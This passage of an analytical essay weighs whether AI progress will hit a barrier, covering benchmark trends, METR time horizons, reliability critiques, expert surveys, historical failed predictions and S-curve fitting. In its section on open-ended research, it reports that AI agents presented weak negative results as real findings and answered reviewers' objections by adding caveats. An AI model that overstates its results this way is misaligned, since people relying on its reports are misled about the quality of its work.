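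In long pieces of work, though, the difference between occasional and reliable success matters a great deal. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right half the time, it completes the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the proof in 37 per cent of attempts. Training with rewards can therefore enable a model to produce results that no practical amount of sampling from the original model would have found.

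The method needs a reliable way to check the model's work, and the model must succeed at least occasionally so that there is something to reward. Without a reliable check, developers depend on human examples and ratings, so any limit due to imitation should appear first in work that no program can check.

### Scores up to December 2026

Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a difficulty for each test and a capability for each model, so that a model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the two. The best score on this scale can keep rising as long as someone adds harder tests. It was 142.7 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 154.0 in November 2025 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

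Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year. Models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. The rise in the best score has not slowed, as it would if scores were approaching a ceiling. But the scale is arbitrary, so a steady rise in score need not mean a steady rise in usefulness.

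The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people but hard for machines. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The leading models scored below 10 per cent when the test appeared in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best model at the time scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July.

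GPT-6 Astra received two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Only the lower score is comparable with the earlier ones. The higher score suggests that much of Astra's apparent weakness was due to the Standard harness.

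FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Scores can no longer rise, so a plateau on this test in 2027 would not show that AI had reached a limit.

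### METR's time horizon

METR avoids a fixed maximum by measuring tasks in human working time. People first do the tasks, most of which involve programming, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 per cent.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that, by this measure, GPT-4 could do 4-minute tasks in March 2023, GPT-5 could do 3-hour tasks in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Fitting the curve requires tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its collection contained relatively few tasks too hard for the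 newest models.

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. An earlier forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gave the same tenfold rate, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figures do not yet show this slowdown.

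Critics mainly complain that the tasks are unlike real work and that the people who supplied the human times were a small and unrepresentative group. Nathan Witkin makes both complaints in *Against the METR graph*. He lists differences from real work that METR itself had acknowledged: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of limited resources, and few penalize mistakes.

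The other complaint is that half the attempts fail. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a graph of 50 per cent success doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the central problem with these systems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Tasks had to be 10.7 times shorter for the odds of success to rise from even to 4 to 1. If METR's curve kept that shape at higher success rates, Opus 4.5 would have reached 95 per cent only on two-minute tasks and 99 per cent only on seven-second tasks. The curve may well be wrong so far from the data, but even the measured success rates are too low to trust the model with a week's work unchecked.

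Reliability has also improved. The 80 per cent horizon reached about 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, although METR had revised its tasks in the meantime. Marcus's point is therefore about how far reliable performance lags behind the headline figure, and nothing in the graph suggests that reliability has stopped improving.

### Success rates inside AI companies

Evidence from ordinary work at AI companies suggests that models are less capable than tests indicate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. He finds that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on Epoch AI's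 index and METR's tests would be roughly 6 hours for Google, or 41 times as long, and 9 hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long.

Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. Even after allowing for that, models would be three or four times worse at real work than the tests imply. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts did.

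OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at a given modest success rate had at least doubled in seven months. Naam's figure can stay low despite this if many failures on short tasks have causes other than length, such as misunderstanding what a colleague wants.

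Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The company still found weaknesses in the agents' research judgement and experiment planning, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

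### Research without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of research judgement so far. The test used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

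The agents did all the engineering without help and chose directions close to those of the human researchers. But the human reviewers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They spent less than half the budget for the model. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

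Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and nearly all the failures recurred. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The experiment shows only what agents could not do in mid-2026, so it doesn't show whether they are improving.

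METR's November update found a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. We would expect these results if imitation limits models wherever they can't learn from checkable rewards. But we would also expect them if judgement were improving later than programming, and only repeated measurements can distinguish these explanations.

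AI agents can fall behind people even when progress is easy to measure. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster, and each further 1 per cent took human contributors about $2,500 worth of work. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise (The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*). The project's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable but many were not very original.

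Models also seem to be poor at learning on the job. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether an AI improves with practice at a complex board game, and the first results suggested that models struggle to do so. New employees spend months learning how their company works, so this weakness could affect many kinds of work.

AI is further behind on physical tasks. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which software controls a simulated robot doing 50 household chores, scored 26 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished chores. That result is a year old, and superhuman AI as defined here concerns cognitive work, but physical ability still matters for sciences that need a person or a robot to handle the equipment.

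### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A ceiling on AI progress might go undetected for longer if AI now helps to improve AI. The strongest evidence that it does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

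Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

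Before METR's report appeared, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simpler model than his, each gain in capability leads, through better research, to a further gain r times as large. A first gain of 10 points then grows to a total of 10/(1 − r) if r is below 1, and without limit if r is 1 or more. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total is 11 to 12.5 points.

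METR's result doesn't refute Naam's estimate. AI could double the speed of research once, when researchers begin to use it for most of their work, without doubling it again with each later improvement. But the estimate depends on data from a period when agents failed at most long tasks, and Naam accepts that he could be wrong.

If the loop is as weak as Naam thinks, that is a reason to doubt a runaway explosion, but it isn't evidence of a barrier. Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. He also argues that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources because ideas become harder to find. If so, the straight line in Epoch AI's index will bend when spending on AI stops growing, even if machine learning has no limit of its own.

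## Predictions of a barrier, past and present

Measurements show how capable AI is now, but whether it will keep improving is partly a matter of judgement. Since 1960, experts have predicted that computers would never do certain things, and many of those predictions are now old enough to check.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to work full time on machine translation, probably the first such job anywhere. By 1960 he had concluded that no computer would ever translate as well as an expert without human help. He explained why in an appendix to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it.

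Readers know at once that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. If the target language has separate words for the two, a translation program has to choose between them, and for that it needs the rough sizes of the objects as well as a dictionary and the sentence's grammar. Bar-Hillel considered giving the machine a universal encyclopedia but dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical", because people know an almost endless number of such facts and work out new ones whenever they need them.

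This was a real limit for the programs of 1960, which relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding ended. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to estimate translations statistically from millions of sentences that existed in both English and French. Neural networks replaced those methods in the 2010s, and today's language models interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly. By learning to predict huge amounts of text about children, boxes and pens, they have learned a good deal about how these things relate, without anyone having to enter the sizes of toy boxes.

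Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes knowledge of the world. His mistake was to assume that someone would have to write that knowledge down.

### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Whenever it gives a wrong answer in training, a simple rule adjusts the weights. The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

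In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that a network with one layer of adjustable weights could not do some very simple tasks. The most famous example is exclusive-or, which requires firing for either of two inputs but not for both. A perceptron, like a single point neuron, fails at this because if each input alone is enough to make it fire, the two together are as well.

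Adding a second layer solves the problem. Let the inputs x and y each be 0 or 1. Unit A fires when x + y is more than 0.5, and unit B when x + y is more than 1.5. The output unit fires when A − B is more than 0.5.

| x | y | A (at least one input) | B (both inputs) | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fires |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fires |
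| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | silent |

Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers helped, but nobody had a good way to train them. Rosenblatt's rule compares the output with the right answer, but the examples don't include right answers for A and B. And because each unit either fires or doesn't, a slight change to a weight usually has no effect, so the trainer can't tell whether to raise or lower it. Minsky and Papert wrote that, in their "intuitive judgment", extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile".

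Researchers got past this by replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. They could then use calculus to work backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and find how a small change in any weight would affect the final error. Several people found versions of this method, called backpropagation. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, and exclusive-or was one of their examples. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert doubted that it would work on large problems. Developers now use it to train every leading language model.

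The theorem is still true, and no amount of money will let a single-layer network compute exclusive-or. It is a barrier in the full sense, but only for that one design. Minsky and Papert's judgement about deeper networks, for which they had no proof, turned out to be wrong.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), approved of automation for particular tasks and of computer models of the nervous system. But it harshly criticized the attempt to build general-purpose intelligent machines, mainly citing the combinatorial explosion.

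In chess, for example, a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the next five moves on each side can go 35¹⁰, or 2.8 × 10¹⁵, ways. A computer that examined a billion of them a second would take a month, and looking five moves further ahead would multiply the work by 2.8 × 10¹⁵ again. Lighthill thought programs could escape this growth only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Britain then withdrew support for AI research at most of its universities.

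Computers still face this explosion, and none can search the whole of chess. Programs get round it by ignoring most of the possibilities. Alpha–beta pruning, an old technique, skips any move that cannot change the result, and in the best case it reduces those 2.8 × 10¹⁵ lines to about 105 million. IBM's Deep Blue combined this with special chips and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue still depended on advice from chess experts, as Lighthill would have expected. Programs trained by self-play do not, because they learn from their own games which moves deserve attention. Lighthill had found a permanent limit on exhaustive search, but programs can play chess well without searching exhaustively.

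### Dreyfus and the alchemists

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the broadest early attack on AI, first in a 1965 paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers at the time wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus argued that skilled people don't work that way. A good driver, for example, sees what matters in a busy street without applying rules. A program that relied on rules would need a rule to pick out the relevant facts, then another rule to decide when the first one applied, and so on without end. He also thought intelligence depended on having a body.

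Cyc is probably the fairest test of Dreyfus's argument about rules. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense as formal statements. Its staff entered millions of them over the following decades, but the result fell far short of a person's common sense, so Dreyfus was right about the method. When he reissued the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he took neural networks more seriously, though he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do.

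Language models have since done much that he thought computers could not do, so the title of his book looks wrong. But they succeeded by learning from examples rather than by following the hand-written rules he had attacked.

His comparison with alchemy holds up surprisingly well. The alchemists had some real successes, which encouraged them to keep trying to make gold, but chemical reactions cannot turn one element into another because they leave the atomic nucleus unchanged. The alchemists' method therefore faced a true barrier, although their goal was possible. In 1980, physicists in Berkeley used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold.

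### Three recent walls

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who objects that METR's graph shows too little about reliability, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered networks. Marcus argued that these networks make mistakes in unusual situations and can't be relied on to state facts correctly, and that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He recommended combining networks with explicit symbols and rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Progress hadn't stopped, although models still make things up.

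The next warnings came from inside the industry. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's upcoming model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from training larger models on more text had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped offering it to outside developers within months.

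These reports seem to have been broadly accurate about that kind of training, and the scaling formulas do predict diminishing returns. But OpenAI had shown the first of its reasoning models in September 2024, two months before the reports appeared. Training models by trial and error and letting them reason longer before answering soon produced large gains in mathematics and programming.

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 after enormous publicity. According to Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, its benchmark gains over the previous model were marginal and many users liked it less. Technical faults and a quickly reversed decision to cut off access to older models made the launch worse. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan declared the idea of imminent human-level AI effectively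 disproved.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, so it didn't test what further scaling could do. Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November 2025, and by February 2026 Anthropic's best model could do tasks about four times as long as GPT-5 could, on METR's measure.

Marcus has not withdrawn his main objection, which is about reliability, and the evidence for it is still good. He has been less successful at predicting particular achievements. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast something like the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Marcus has also argued that models which use programming tools support his case for combining neural networks with symbols. The Riemann proof is a fairly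 good example of that combination, since it relied on a formal language and a checker that follows exact rules.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta at the end of 2025, thinks language models are the wrong design. He wants to build "world models" that learn from physical data as well as text. If he is right, the companies spending the most on language models will stall, but machine learning will not have met a barrier, because world models are also built with machine learning.

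### What surveys of experts have found

The surveys below asked different people different questions, so their results can't be put on one scale.

| Survey | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Even odds by 2042 that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published 2025 | 475, mostly academics | 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI |
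| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | About 340 experts | A quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | 3.9% thought that human-level AI cannot be built |

Articles about an AI wall often cite the AAAI figure, but the question was only about scaling up the approaches of the day. Someone can expect those to fail and still expect human-level AI. Most respondents to the Cybernews survey, which asked about both, seem to have held roughly that view. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4 per cent said that human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 3.9 per cent, or four people, thought it impossible. Another 22.3 per cent thought it already existed. The survey had only 103 answers, so none of these percentages is precise.

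AI Impacts has surveyed the largest sample and has repeated its questions since 2016. Respondents' date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, published in September 2026 (Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026)). But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Only 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less.

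Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. The AI Impacts sample did not give a similar estimate until more than a decade later. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record on this question, so it is hard to know how far to trust them.

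They do have a track record on smaller questions, and recently most of them have been too cautious. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, less than two years after the survey. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that the public and the superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world politics, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much.

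Todd is scoring his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and 18 months of fast progress will make any bold forecaster look good. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Still, the results weaken the case for citing cautious experts as evidence of a coming stall.

### Official reports and the possibility of a stall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It considers it equally plausible that progress will continue at its present rate, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

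Bengio was more definite in January 2026. In remarks that Landymore quotes, he told *The Guardian* there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", but he called a stall an unlikely "minority scenario". He described the wall as an unforeseen difficulty to which researchers "don't find any solution quickly". That would be a stall, possibly a very expensive one for investors, but his description allows for a later solution.

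Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel to assess the field every five years. Its third report, from November 2026, says that scaling is running into shortages of data and computing power (Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). The twelve-member panel, which includes Toby Walsh, expects developers to turn to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. The panel also warns that the next five years could be as surprising as the last five if the pace holds, according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*.

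The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from the same Stanford institute that runs AI100, states that AI capability "is not plateauing". The two publications are compatible, because one method can reach its limits while the field as a whole speeds up.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters brought their dates forward because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The group uses this term for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before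 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

The group has moved its forecast both later and earlier within a year. At the end of 2025 it had moved its dates later, and its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027* (The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*). Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of its forecasting model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration that METR then appeared to find. Lifland and colleagues say that their model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. The forecast moved by years in response to one report, much of which Anthropic redacted, so it can easily move back.

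Others made stronger or more cautious forecasts. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the shorter forecasts were a step in the right direction but that some people were overreacting, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. On 18 November OpenAI published its own research, which found only a small increase in the speed of its models' progress on a measure similar to METR's, as Mother Jones reported. These people disagree about whether AI research is about to accelerate uncontrollably, but hardly any of them expects it to stop for good.

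### Why "never" can only be proved wrong

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) comes close to claiming that predictions of a barrier always fail. It treats claims of impossibility as an illusion, on the grounds that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago.

Events can settle a prediction of "never" only by proving it wrong. Any list of settled "never" predictions will therefore consist entirely of failures, even if some of the unsettled ones are correct, so we can't judge how reliable such predictions are by counting the failures.

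The predictions of Bar-Hillel, Lighthill and Dreyfus failed because each man identified a real weakness in the programs of his day and then assumed that later programs would share it. Minsky and Papert proved their result for one kind of network and guessed about the rest. So a limit on today's language models, however well established, is weak evidence about machines in general. Anyone who predicts a barrier has to explain why it would also apply to methods that nobody has invented yet. Penrose and van Rooij both saw this and tried to supply a general proof, so their arguments deserve more attention than a list of chatbot errors.

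The old cases are also weak evidence about a ceiling above the human level. People can translate a sentence, recognise a shape and cope with a busy street, so it was always possible for some physical system to do these things. There is no similar guarantee for abilities far beyond those of the best people. Machines have surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, but in those games a computer can determine exactly who has won.

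Optimists have a poor record too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists many more such predictions, but only failed ones, so it can't show how often optimists are wrong either.

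But those failures do show how long a method's limits can last. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the paper that made backpropagation popular, and translation programs got Bar-Hillel's sentence wrong for more than half a century. Researchers got past the barriers of 2024 and 2025 within months because a new method was already available. If present methods stop producing progress before anyone has a replacement, the next advance could again take decades.

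## How to tell a barrier from a slow approach

A gap of several decades between one method and the next could easily look like a barrier to people living through it. A barrier, a shortage of money and a test on which systems already score near the maximum all produce the same flat line on a graph. To find the cause, researchers have to change something, such as the funding or the test, and see whether the line rises.

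| Cause of the flat line | Ten times more resources | A new method | A better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | No gain past the same point | No gain past the same point | Shows the same halt |
| Slow approach | A small gain, about as large as earlier results predict | May speed progress up | Shows slow progress |
| Temporary stall | Little or no gain | Progress resumes | Shows the same halt |
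| Fault of measurement | A gain that the old test misses | A gain that the old test misses | Reveals the missing gains |

A temporary stall looks the same as a barrier until someone finds a new method that restores progress. Nobody can try every method, so failed attempts can't prove that a barrier exists. Plateaus are also hard to predict.

### How late an S-curve bends

Forecasters often model a technology that will reach a limit with an S-curve, which rises faster and faster and then levels off. The standard example is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

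y′ = k(1 − y/L)y,

where y is the present level, y′ is the speed at which it rises, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, its inflection point, and flattens after that.

Let x be the level that the matching exponential, the one with no ceiling, would have reached by the same date. Solving the equation gives y = x/(1 + x/L), so the fraction by which the real curve falls short is

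(x − y)/x = y/L.

The shortfall equals the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose the time horizon of AI systems, the length of task they succeed at half the time, has a ceiling of 160 hours, or about a month of work.

| Share of ceiling reached | Actual horizon | Matching exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 hours | 1.62 hours |
| 10% | 16 hours | 17.8 hours |
| 25% | 40 hours | 53 hours |
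| 50% | 80 hours | 160 hours |
| 90% | 144 hours | 1,440 hours |

METR's measurements are much too rough to show the early differences. In January 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 170 to 729. The top of that interval is 2.28 times the estimate, so a single reading would remain compatible with the exponential until the horizon had reached 56 per cent of its ceiling (1 − 1/2.28), by which point it could no longer double. For Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimate of 12 hours and an interval reaching 66 hours, the figure is 82 per cent.

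A trend fitted to many models can reveal a smaller slowdown than a single model's result can. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to y/L, the horizon as a fraction of its ceiling. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. Slowing from 131 to 161 days per doubling would cut the growth rate by 19 per cent, so a ceiling could become visible when the horizon was about a fifth of the way up to it. But measuring the slower rate would take several new models, and a logistic curve that initially doubled every 131 days would climb from a fifth of its ceiling to half in under nine months. Forecasters would therefore probably confirm the slowdown only when it was well under way.

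### Why fitted ceilings move

More precise measurements would not entirely solve the problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow down. Such curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.5, where the one with the lowest ceiling starts to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point would give no information about which ceiling is real.

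A computer will still estimate a ceiling from such data. Sandberg and colleagues find that these fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used such a curve to predict that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. For decades, forecasters announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating an early estimate of a ceiling as a lower bound.

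The same thing seems to have happened with AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had passed on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) had tried the same type of curve and placed the inflection point far in the future.

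The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of a little under two hours in the data that Ge and colleagues used. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so theirs implied a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper came out, and by November the leading models had horizons of about a working week on METR's longer tasks. Ge and colleagues considered both their curve and continued exponential growth plausible, and they didn't offer the curve as a rigorous forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't fit logistic curves because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

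### Errors with and without a floor

Researchers can also plot a model's error against the computing power, C, used to train it. In a simple power law,

error = A/C^b,

every tenfold increase in C cuts the error by the same percentage, and the error can get as close to zero as anyone will pay for. If the formula has a constant term,

error = E + A/C^b,

extra computing reduces only the part of the error above the floor, E. In the table below, the error without a floor falls by 10 per cent at each step. The other has a floor of 0.5, and the part above it falls by 20 per cent.

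| Computing power | Error without a floor | Error with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 |

The two formulas give identical results after the first tenfold increase and differ by about 1 per cent after the second. If measurements were accurate to 2 per cent, it would take a thousandfold increase to tell them apart. A company might well run out of money before it found out which was right. As with the language-model scaling laws, a floor on error isn't necessarily a limit on intelligence.

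### One S-curve after another

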